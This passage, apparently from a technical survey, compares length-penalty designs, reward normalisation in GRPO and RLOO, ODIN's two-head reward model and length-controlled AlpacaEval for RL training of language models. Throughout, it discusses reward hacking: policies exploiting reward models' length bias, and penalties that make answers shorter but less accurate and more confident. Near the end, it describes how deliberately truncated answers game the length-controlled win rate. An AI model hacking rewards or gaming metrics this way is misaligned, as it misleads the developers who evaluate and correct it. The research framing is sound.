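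They tried this on summarisation with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using one reward for completeness and another for factuality. For comparison, they trained separate policies on different weighted sums of the two rewards. They measured the area between each frontier and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. The two methods were close. Separate training did slightly better on news articles (0.340, against 0.367 for averaging), while averaging did slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176, against 1.186 for separate training).

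Rame and colleagues also tested a penalty directly, by rewarding a simulated humanoid for speed minus α times the sum of its squared actions. They trained one policy at α = 0 and another at α = 1, and averaging the two gave a good range of compromises. A policy trained at α = 0.5 did slightly better than the averaged ones.

Averaging is not guaranteed to work in general. It seems to depend on the policies staying close to a shared pretrained model, and it fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues proved that averaging is nearly optimal, but only for a simplified case with quadratic rewards.

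Averaging can also trade accuracy against length. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixed a model that answers directly with one that reasons at length. Some mixtures were more accurate than the direct model and used fewer tokens than the reasoning one. However, the results may not change evenly with the mixing weight. With a 30-billion-parameter model, *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) found that most of the improvement on AIME 2024 came between weights of 0.60 and 0.63. A search in steps of 0.1 would miss nearly all the models in that range.

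### Giving the policy the weights

Training one policy for many weights is an older idea than chatbots based on large language models. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, used it to balance success against length in systems that helped people find restaurants, hotels, televisions or laptops. The reward added points for completing the user's task, usually 20, and subtracted points for every turn of the conversation, usually 1.

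For each of six domains, Ultes and colleagues trained a policy on 3,000 simulated dialogues, drawing random weights for each dialogue and giving them to the policy as an input. They then tested it at nine different weightings. Training a separate policy for each weighting took 9,000 dialogues per domain. In every domain, success levelled off once its weight was high enough. The team manually chose a weight near the start of this plateau and trained a new policy with it.

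| Domain | Success, usual weight | Success, chosen weight | Turns, usual → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 → 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 → 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 → 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 → 8.0 |
| Televisions | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 → 7.4 |
| Laptops | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 → 8.7 |

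The search improved success in five domains, and in two of them the dialogues did not get longer. It failed for Cambridge restaurants because the single policy's curve differed from the separately trained policies' curve, so the team gave success too little weight. An approximate frontier can save a lot of training, but separate runs are still useful for checking the chosen weight and some on either side.

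Later work applied the idea to language models. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi et al., 2024) trains steerable models on two summarisation datasets and reports better trade-offs than earlier methods. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan et al., 2025) puts the objective weights in the prompt. At each training step, the policy generates two responses to a prompt with randomly chosen weights. Reward models score both responses on every objective, and a DPO update makes the one with the higher weighted total more likely.

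One of their tests partly swept over length, because one reward favoured concise summaries and the other favoured comprehensive ones. The single policy's frontier was above those of most alternatives, including rewarded soups. Averaging two policies trained with online DPO reached higher scores on each reward but gave worse compromises between the two. These are proxy frontiers, because the scores came from the same reward models that guided training. A separate language model judge also preferred the single policy's responses.

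The input can be a simple text label instead of a set of numbers. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) paired labels such as "Response Length: LONG" with different length penalties during training, so users could later choose a length by including the corresponding label.

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) combined averaging with conditioning in a method called LambdaMix. It adds a small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter, for each objective. The weights chosen for the objectives determine both how the adapters mix and how much each reward counts, and they vary throughout training. On a 9-billion-parameter model, one run with 32,000 responses covered any weighting, while training separate policies for five weightings took 160,000. With equal weights on helpfulness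 and harmlessness, LambdaMix outscored all ten separately trained policies on both rewards.

They also counted reversals, cases where raising an objective's weight lowered its average score. This can't happen at an exact optimum without a KL term. On the same model and task, LambdaMix had one reversal over eleven weightings, while a policy with the weights in its prompt had five. LambdaMix also differs from the ideal sweep because it rescales each reward separately within every group of responses before applying the weights, whereas standard GRPO rescales only the combined reward. An objective's effective weight therefore depends on how much its scores vary in that group, and training doesn't necessarily maximise any fixed weighted sum. On mathematics problems with added instructions, separate rescaling improved the frontier for two models and worsened it for two others.

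Tracing a frontier does not require retraining the policy. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict how much text remains at each point in a response. During generation, the method multiplies each candidate token's probability by an exponential factor based on this prediction, much as π_α reweights whole responses. Varying the strength of the factor gives different lengths. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method got about 63% of answers right at around 200 tokens, compared with 6% for a hard token limit.

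## The forms a length penalty takes

The penalty in the previous section was the same amount per token for every response. Other designs differ in which responses they penalise and in how the penalty grows with length. The training algorithm also matters, because some algorithms rescale the reward in a way that undoes the developer's choice of weight.

### A price for every token

With a fixed penalty of α per token, a response of L tokens that earns reward r scores r − αL. Suppose a checkable reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At α = 0.0001, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 0.7 and a wrong one of 1,000 tokens scores −0.1. At α = 0.001, the correct answer scores −2 and the wrong one −1, so training favours the wrong one.

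Learned rewards vary in spread from one reward model to another, so the same α can be mild with one and harsh with the next. The penalty that Singhal and colleagues tried allows for this:

r + (1 − L/N) · s

Here N is the desired maximum response length, and s is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in each batch. Each token therefore incurs a penalty of s/N. If s is 0.8 and N is 200, the penalty is 0.004 per token, so 50 extra tokens must raise the reward by 0.2 to offset their penalty.

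This penalty often made training fail, as did penalising only the length beyond a threshold, and stricter versions generally did worse. The reward models relied heavily on length, which may have left the language model little else to learn from.

### A free allowance

Some developers penalise length only when a response approaches the maximum. The simplest version is a hard cutoff, which truncates any response that reaches the maximum. A truncated response usually counts as wrong because it has no final answer. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses a hard cutoff as one of its baselines.

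A gentler version adds a buffer before the maximum. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, start from this standard penalty:

penalty = ( L − (L_max − B) ) / B

L_max is the maximum length and B is the width of the buffer. Responses shorter than L_max − B receive no penalty. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) uses a maximum of 4,096 tokens and a buffer of 2,500, so its penalty starts at 1,596 tokens. The formula subtracts 0.5 from the reward for a response of 2,846 tokens and 1 for a response at the limit. A 1,500-token response receives no penalty even if it is padded. *When Rewards Disagree* leaves such padding unpenalised because rewarding brevity below the target could lead the model to cut too much.

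*FrogNano* (2026), which trains a coding agent, uses a logarithm instead of a straight line. A successful run of n tokens earns

1 − α ln(n/N)

if n exceeds the free allowance N, and 1 otherwise. Beyond the allowance, each doubling of length costs the same, about 0.69α, so the price per token falls as runs get longer. Failed runs earn zero whatever their length.

### Charging only correct answers

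Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, also charge only correct answers, but compare each one with the other correct answers to the same prompt:

reward = 1 − α · σ( (L − mean) / SD ) if correct, and 0 if wrong

The mean and standard deviation (SD) are calculated from the lengths of the correct answers, σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and α is at least 0 and below 1. Later papers call this RLOO-LP, after the training algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out. In RLOO, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers in its group.

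For example, suppose α = 0.4 and two answers in a group of four are correct, at 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. The correct answers have a mean length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000. The shorter one is one standard deviation below the mean, and σ(−1) is 0.27, so its reward is 1 − 0.4 × 0.27, or 0.89. The longer one gets 0.71 and the two incorrect answers get 0. Those three rewards average 0.24, so the shorter answer's advantage is about 0.66.

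| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.53 | −0.67 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.53 | −0.67 |

Training still makes both correct answers more likely, but it favours the shorter one.

The comparison is relative, so the pressure to shorten answers does not weaken as they get shorter. If every correct answer became half as long, the mean and standard deviation of the lengths would also halve, and the rewards would stay the same.

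*HMPO* (2026) uses a token budget b that adapts during training. If a correct answer's length n is below b, its reward is cos(πn/2b) plus a constant, capped at 1. Correct answers at or above the budget get zero reward, as do wrong answers.

These designs penalise length wherever it occurs in the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead try to penalise the least useful parts. They set the target at the median length of the correct answers in the group and give a longer answer of length L a total penalty of λ(L − target)/target, where λ is the weight. They then split the reasoning into steps, measure how much each step raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and put most of the penalty on the steps that raise it least. The penalty affects training only when the final answer is correct.

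### Discounts for hard problems

A fixed charge may discourage the long reasoning that hard problems need. The adaptive length penalty (ALP), which Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, introduced, therefore depends on how often the policy solves the prompt. In the form that Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give, the reward is

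1 or 0 for correctness − β · L · max(p, 1/K)

Here β is the penalty weight, K is the number of answers in the group and p is the share that are correct. With K = 8, the penalty per token is β if all eight answers are correct and β/8 if one or none is. It is the same for correct and wrong answers in the group, and it rises during training as the policy learns to solve a prompt.

In their runs, Pardinas and colleagues multiply the buffer penalty for a correct answer by p, the fraction of the time that the policy solves the prompt. A wrong answer receives the full penalty. For example, if the policy solves a prompt a quarter of the time, an answer that ends halfway through the buffer loses 0.125 if it is correct and 0.5 if it is wrong.

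Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use length itself as the sign of difficulty. They object that RLOO-LP standardises lengths within each prompt, so a spread from 7,000 to 10,000 tokens on a hard problem matters as much as one from 300 to 600 on an easy problem. Their reward for a correct answer is

1 + α / L^γ

and a wrong answer earns zero. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, going from 300 to 600 tokens costs 0.068, while going from 7,000 to 10,000 costs only 0.008. The weakness is that a policy that already spends 7,000 tokens on an easy problem gets the discount too.

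At the ideal optimum described in the previous section, applying the same α to every prompt gives the highest reward, after the KL term, for whatever average length results. The case for discounting the penalty on some prompts therefore depends on real training falling short of that ideal. Early in training, for instance, correct answers to hard prompts are rare, and the full penalty could eliminate long attempts before the policy has learned which of them work.

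### Short wrong answers against long correct ones

A wrong answer can outscore a correct one under some formulas but not others. The table compares scores before the algorithm turns them into advantages, using a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

| Design | Can a short wrong answer outscore a long correct one? |
|---|---|
| Fixed charge per token | Yes, if α times the difference in length exceeds 1 |
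| ALP | Yes, if β · max(p, 1/K) times the difference in length exceeds 1 |
| Logarithmic charge on successes | Yes, if α ln(n/N) exceeds 1 |
| Buffer before the maximum | No, but they tie when the correct answer is at the limit |
| *HMPO* | No, but they tie when the correct answer reaches the budget |
| RLOO-LP | No |
| Ling and colleagues' power formula | No |

Arora and Zanette proved that RLOO-LP loses no accuracy at the ideal optimum, provided that every prompt has a correct response and the policy can learn to give it every time. A real policy often can't, and its shorter method may be less reliable than its longer one. Suppose a correct answer earns 0.89 with the short method and 0.71 with the long one, as in the worked example. If the long method succeeds 90% of the time, it earns 0.64 on average, and the short method earns the same with a success rate of only 72%. Training could therefore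 reduce accuracy by 18 points even though no wrong answer outscores a correct one.

### When the weight cancels

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can remove the penalty weight from the advantages. Suppose every answer in a group is correct and answer i earns 1 − αf_i, where f_i is its length term. The average is 1 − α · mean(f) and the standard deviation is α · SD(f), so

A_i = −α( f_i − mean(f) ) / ( α · SD(f) ) = −( f_i − mean(f) ) / SD(f)

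In a group with only the two correct answers from the worked example, GRPO cancels the weight α when it divides by the standard deviation. The rewards are 0.89 and 0.71 at α = 0.4, and 0.9989 and 0.9971 at α = 0.004, but the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages shrink from ±0.18 to ±0.0018.

Arora and Zanette calculated that when rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer gets an advantage of √3, about 1.73, for any α above zero. That equals the advantage of the only correct answer in a group of four, so GRPO can push as hard for brevity on an easy prompt as for correctness on a hard one. When they added GRPO's division by the standard deviation to their own method, response length fell quickly and accuracy fell sharply. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) chose RLOO over GRPO because of reports that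 length penalties could make GRPO policies collapse abruptly.

The weight still matters in groups that mix correct and wrong answers, because the difference in correctness dominates the standard deviation. In the group of four, GRPO's advantages for the two correct answers differ by 0.46 at α = 0.4 and by 0.04 at α = 0.04. Under GRPO, a length penalty with a small weight therefore barely affects mixed groups but acts at full strength on prompts that the policy always solves.

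This probably explains how ALP cut token use by about half with such a small penalty. Xiang and colleagues trained with GRPO and set β to 10⁻⁷, so 10,000 tokens lowered the reward by at most 0.001. But when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, β and the solve rate cancel out of the advantage. In an all-wrong group, the shortest answer therefore gets the largest advantage, although ALP was meant to leave hard prompts alone. RLOO-LP avoids this problem because all the rewards in such a group are zero.

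Developers can avoid the cancellation by discarding some groups. Before applying the length penalty, *FrogNano* removes groups whose task rewards are all the same, so the penalty acts only in groups with mixed results. The drawback is that prompts the policy always solves, where shortening would be safest, no longer contribute to training.

### Correctness and length in one normalised reward

Even in mixed groups, adding two rewards before normalising them loses information. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. GRPO gives the responses the same pair of advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so a response that meets both goals provides no stronger training signal than one that meets only one. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then normalises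 across the batch.

Normalising each reward separately does not by itself protect correct answers. Suppose a length reward gives 1 to any answer within a limit, and a group has one short correct answer, one long correct answer and two short wrong ones. The advantages below leave out GDPO's batch step, which does not change their order.

| Answer | Added, then normalised | Normalised separately | Normalised separately, length reward only if correct |
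|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 1.73 | 1.58 | 2.73 |
| Long, correct | −0.58 | −0.73 | 0.42 |
| Short, wrong (two) | −0.58 | −0.42 | −1.58 |

If the length reward is added to the correctness reward, the long correct answer ties with the wrong ones, and if the two rewards are normalised separately, it falls below them. Making the length reward conditional on correctness puts the long correct answer back above the wrong ones.

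Liu and colleagues tested both changes on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 4,000-token limit. These are the results on AIME competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

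The differences were smaller on easier problems, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead. Karouzos and Aletras also found mixed results with separate rescaling, so it may not help in every case.

Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on the length reward. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and the number rose clearly only at 0.25. Cancellation can't fully explain this, because the same thing happened under GDPO, which applies the weights after normalising within the group. The team argues that the policy maximised the length reward first because it was much easier to earn. When the length reward was given only for correct answers, lowering its weight steadily increased the number of long answers.

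Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation, but this does not fully solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and format, and it never produced the required format. The model produced it 76% of the time when trained with standard GRPO and 81% with GDPO.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, found a different problem with a shared baseline. Suppose correct answers earn 1 − γL, where γ is the charge per token, and wrong ones earn 0. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the advantage of a correct answer before any division is

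(1 − n/G) − γ( L − (n/G) · mean length of correct answers )

The formula should compare L with the mean length of the correct answers, but it multiplies that mean by the share of answers that are correct. In the group of four, this lowers the comparison length from 2,000 tokens to 1,000. The 1,000-token answer is therefore not rewarded for being short, and the 3,000-token one is penalised for 2,000 excess tokens instead of 1,000. RLOO-LP has a similar problem, which is why the shorter correct answer in the worked example had an advantage of 0.66 instead of 0.67.

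Their method, DDCA, calculates an ordinary RLOO advantage for correctness and a second one for length among the correct answers only. It multiplies the length advantage by a weight and by the share of correct answers, which makes the length advantage weaker on hard prompts. With a weight of 0.4, the group of four gets advantages of 0.76, 0.57, −0.67 and −0.67. The shorter correct answer now gains from being short, and the penalty no longer weakens the signal against wrong answers.

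On GSM8K, GRPO with a fixed penalty on length cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. DDCA reached 85.0% with 1,211 tokens. The lengths are so different that the fixed penalty may simply have been too large.

DRPO, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues compared, leaves the reward unchanged and weights correct answers by exp((1 − L/C)/λ), where L is the answer's length and C is the maximum length. With C = 16,000 and λ = 0.1, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens gets about 3.5 times the weight of one of 3,000. Because DRPO normalises the weights among correct answers only, it never trains the model to make a correct answer less likely for being long.

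### When no answer is simply correct

Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no clear line between correct and wrong, and the rewards in a group are often close together. A small length adjustment can then decide which responses training encourages. Suppose four responses have quality rewards of 0.62, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.48, with an average of 0.55. If the last two are short and each gets a bonus of 0.10, the average rises to 0.60. The second response is now below average, although its own reward hasn't changed, and the third is now above average.

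Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often such reversals happen with GR³, a method that multiplies each reward by a factor based on the response's length relative to its group. The rewards must not be negative, because shrinking a negative reward would raise it. On stored groups of responses, GR³ reversed the sign of 11.73% of advantages. When the team converted the same quality rewards to two values, in four different ways, the reversal rate averaged 0.30%.

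Their own method, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

new advantage = quality advantage + λ_g · h_i

The factor h_i runs from 0 to 1. It is above zero only if response i has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average length of such responses. In the example, if the first response has 400 tokens and the second 600, only the first gets a bonus. The bonus never changes an advantage's sign, but it can give a short response a higher advantage than a slightly better long one if both were already above average.

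The group's scale λ_g depends on how far apart the favoured responses are in quality. If s_all is the gap between the group's highest reward and its 25th percentile, and s_+ is the range of rewards among the favoured responses, then approximately

λ_g = ( β_max · s_all − (β_max − β_min) · s_+ ) / SD of the quality rewards

where β_max and β_min are settings. Brevity counts for more when the favoured responses are about equally good.

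Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with GR³ and with GRLC, an NVIDIA method that adds length adjustments and conciseness bonuses to the reward. At settings that made responses about 30% shorter than training on quality alone, QGLAS kept 98–102% of the average quality gain on two models, while the other methods kept 68–76%. A version with a fixed bonus strength also preserved every sign but kept substantially less of the gain, so avoiding sign reversals can't fully explain QGLAS's result. Despite the average gain, scores on IFBench, which tests instruction following, fell below the starting model's under every method, including training on quality alone.

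## Comparing training methods at equal length

DDCA's higher accuracy on GSM8K may have come from its much longer answers. One way to control for length is to train models with each method at many settings, then compare those whose answers have about the same average length. *ODIN*, by researchers at the University of Maryland and Nvidia, turned this idea into a general test for RLHF. The team plotted each model's score against its average length and compared the methods' frontiers, counting a method as better if it scored higher at the same length.

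Gao and colleagues could measure over-optimisation more directly because their gold reward model had also labelled the training comparisons. Here humans labelled the comparisons, so there was no such model to check against. A language model judged the outputs instead, and lengths were matched to limit its bias.

### The test

The starting model was Vicuna-7B, an open chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens. The team trained reward models on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. It then trained policies on 7,494 prompts and tested them on 300 open-ended prompts from another dataset, LIMA.

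For each test prompt, GPT-4 rated the policy's answer and Vicuna's answer from 1 to 10. It did this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because the order affects its ratings. The policy won if it was ahead at least once and never behind. The team then calculated

win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / n

where n is the number of prompts. With 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties, the score is 70. A score of 50 means that the policy and Vicuna were level. The win score is not a percentage: a score of 70 corresponds to a win rate of 60% if ties count as half, and a policy that won every time would score 150.

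### What each setting did

The PPO sweep covered the learning rate and four other settings, for a full grid of 324 combinations. The team did not finish the runs with the smallest KL weight. Each run took about 11 hours on eight GPUs. The team tested a length penalty in a smaller set of runs.

| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight β | 0.0025 to 0.02 | Heavier weights limited length but lowered the win score |
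| PPO clipping | ±0.1, ±0.2, ±0.4 | The narrowest band raised the frontier by about 2.5 points |
| Responses per batch | 32, 64, 256 | Larger batches gave longer answers and lower scores near Vicuna's length |
| Reward clipping | none, ±2, ±4 | A well-chosen limit raised scores near Vicuna's length |
| Length penalty α | 0.00005 to 0.001 per token | Raised the frontier |

The batch result surprised the team. Each update used 32 responses, so with a batch of 256, seven-eighths of the responses came from an older version of the policy. The team had expected older responses to reduce hacking because the policy that wrote them had less time to learn to hack.

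Reward clipping replaces any reward above a limit c with c, and any reward below −c with −c. At c = 2, rewards of 1.5, 2.5 and 4 become 1.5, 2 and 2. The policy then gains nothing by raising a reward from 2.5 to 4, which it might do by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Clipping works against any hacking that produces extreme rewards, even if it is unrelated to length. But the policy also stops learning from real improvements above the limit. In the team's tests, a limit of 1 was too strict for ReMax, a simpler algorithm than PPO. ReMax has no value model, and its baseline is the reward for the response the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

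The settings also interacted. With reward clipping, the KL weight made little difference when responses were about as long as Vicuna's, and PPO clipping ranges of ±0.1 and ±0.4 both did better than ±0.2. The team found no simple rule for tuning the settings together, which was one reason they changed the reward model instead.

### A reward model with two heads

The last layer of a reward model, called the head, computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers with which the network represents a response. The new reward model, also called ODIN, has two heads, which produce a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. Training minimises three losses at once.

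The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores:

−log σ( r_Q(x, y_w) + r_L(x, y_w) − r_Q(x, y_l) − r_L(x, y_l) )

Either head can therefore account for why a response won. The correlation loss separates their roles:

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

Here L is the number of tokens and ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score rises exactly in line with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. Finally, the orthogonality loss is

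|W_Q · W_L|

where W_Q and W_L are the two heads' lists of weights. It is zero when the heads respond to independent directions in the network's representation. Setting all the quality weights to zero would also minimise the last two losses, so the team normalises the weights to prevent this.

After training the reward model, the team discards the length head and uses PPO or ReMax to maximise the quality reward r_Q alone. Suppose the preferred response scores 1.0 for quality and 0.8 for length, and the rejected one scores 0.9 and 0.1. The total gap is 0.8, but 0.7 of it comes from the length head. Without that head, the policy gains only 0.1 by moving from the rejected response to the preferred one.

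*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) proposed a similar separation before ODIN, using a main reward model and a second one meant to capture the length bias. ODIN's two heads share a single network, so the second head adds little overhead.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
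| Two heads, no orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Two heads, all three losses | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Removing almost all of the correlation between reward and length lowered accuracy by less than one point, even though the longer answer had won 66% of the test comparisons. But when people preferred the shorter answer, the new reward model still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. Its lower accuracy on these comparisons may be partly legitimate, if longer winners tended to win by clearer margins. Another possible reason is that the correlation loss pools responses to different prompts, so it can fail to remove a preference for length among responses to the same prompt.

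Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of mismatch when they tested a different length correction on five reward models. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, the correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newest models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers.

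### Results at matched lengths

With both PPO and ReMax, ODIN's frontier was above the ordinary reward model's at every length from about 210 tokens up. The team gave less weight to shorter lengths because Vicuna's answers averaged 220 tokens, and much shorter answers might be poor. The ordinary reward model had the advantage of extra runs with reward clipping and a length penalty.

GPT-4 could share some of the reward models' biases, so the team also asked eight college students to compare answers. Each comparison paired a model trained with ODIN with one trained with the ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The pairs came from the two frontiers and had matching average lengths (230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax, and 230 and 240 for PPO). Each comparison used 60 prompts, with at least three ratings per pair of answers. The students preferred the ODIN model in all five comparisons,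 by the widest margin at 260 tokens. With 60 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about 13 points in either direction, so the agreement among the five comparisons is more convincing than any one of them.

In one of the team's examples, the prompt was "Please prove that 3+5=9". ODIN's model replied in 18 tokens that this was incorrect and that the sum is 8. The model trained with PPO and a length penalty also gave the right sum, but used 69 tokens because it also reminded the user that this was basic maths and offered further help. On four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, models matched for response length differed by less than one point.

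### What can distort a frontier

Matching average lengths removes much of the effect of a judge's preference for long answers, but not its other biases. *ODIN* instructed GPT-4 to consider the "level of details", while its guidelines for students favoured brevity. Models with the same average length can also differ in how much their lengths vary. One model might always write 230 tokens, while another writes 60 for half the prompts and 400 for the rest. A judge whose preference for length levels off for long answers will favour the first model.

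The number of runs matters too, because a frontier includes only the best of many noisy scores. If a policy wins 40% of comparisons and loses 30%, its win score on 300 prompts has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The best of ten equally good policies would score about 7 points too high on average if their errors were independent. The real effect is probably smaller, since all the policies answer the same prompts. The ordinary reward model had more runs than ODIN, so extra runs can't explain ODIN's lead, though they could explain smaller differences, such as the 2.5 points from PPO clipping.

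To save money, the team usually tested each run's policy only at step 500, at the last step (702) and at the step with the highest reward on held-out prompts. The frontier could therefore miss a run's best policy if it came before step 500, unless that policy also had the run's highest held-out reward. The grid varied settings but not random seeds, so a good result might be due to chance. Lamparth and colleagues add that every run started from the same model and that the only head-to-head comparison was against a length penalty.

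The protocol also treats length as a measure of hacking. The team chose it because it is easy to measure and usually grows when a policy hacks its reward. But a policy can hack in other ways, and a length penalty may encourage it to. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with penalties of 0, 0.04 and 0.08 per token, using four seeds for each. As the penalty rose, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have missed the damage.

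Hacking can also make answers shorter. The overcorrected reward models that *One Bias After Another* describes could cause this, since they favour short answers. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward was the score from a critic, a network that estimates how good a response is. Long responses in the critic's training data were correct less often. Training on the critic's score with no correction for length shortened responses by 35%. With a full correction, responses grew by 34% and ran into the length limit.

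### Correcting the score afterwards

Training dozens of models to obtain matching lengths is expensive. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which estimates what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

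P(judge prefers m to b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh( (L_m − L_b) / SD ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here m is the model, b the baseline, and θ a model's general strength. L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, and SD is the standard deviation of their difference. The function tanh levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. φ measures how much length sways the judge, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ is how much difficulty affects each model. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term removed:

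100 · average of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

For example, suppose two models are equally strong, φ is 1, and one model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. If we ignore difficulty, the longer answer's predicted win rate is σ(0.76), or 68%, before the correction and 50% after it.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be either concise or detailed. Depending on the instruction, one GPT-4 model's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models, this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

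Dubois and colleagues showed that the correction can be gamed. They cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the short length, so the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, compared with an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

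Changing the length of a model's answers can also raise its length-controlled win rate when nobody is trying to game the metric. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) asked the same model for answers of different lengths, and its length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29%. One possible reason is that φ is the same for every instruction, although extra length helps more on some instructions than on others. The correction also can't separate padding from useful information, so it may penalise both.

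If a model's answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, the length-corrected figure depends heavily on the form of the regression, because few answers of similar length are available to check it against. A length-matched comparison uses real answers at the length in question. However, the regression needs only one trained model per method, which may be why later papers have used it more than full frontiers. Other papers report win rate and length side by side. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) did this for several length corrections and compared them with a length penalty fixed at 0.001 per token. It tested only that one penalty weight, and another might have made a stronger baseline.

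### Later tests of ODIN

Researchers who tried ODIN on other models and data found smaller benefits, or none. Zhao and colleagues trained it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN picked that answer 60.0% of the time, compared with 58.7% for an ordinary reward model. When they used each reward model to choose the best of eight answers, ODIN cut the average length from 170 to 123 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate from 70.3% to 71.6%. With DPO, ODIN barely changed either figure.

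Bu and colleagues tested ODIN with PPO on WebGPT, where its policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. Its answers averaged 206 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy, so a judge that favours longer answers could have hidden a real improvement. Lamparth and colleagues also discuss a 2026 test by Kim and colleagues, in which ODIN's length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary policy. The model that ODIN's policy started from scored 17.0%, so training made it worse and that run may simply have failed.

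Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported the worst result in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO and compared each policy with the starting model.

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 4.1 times |
| Clipped near the running average | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
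| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

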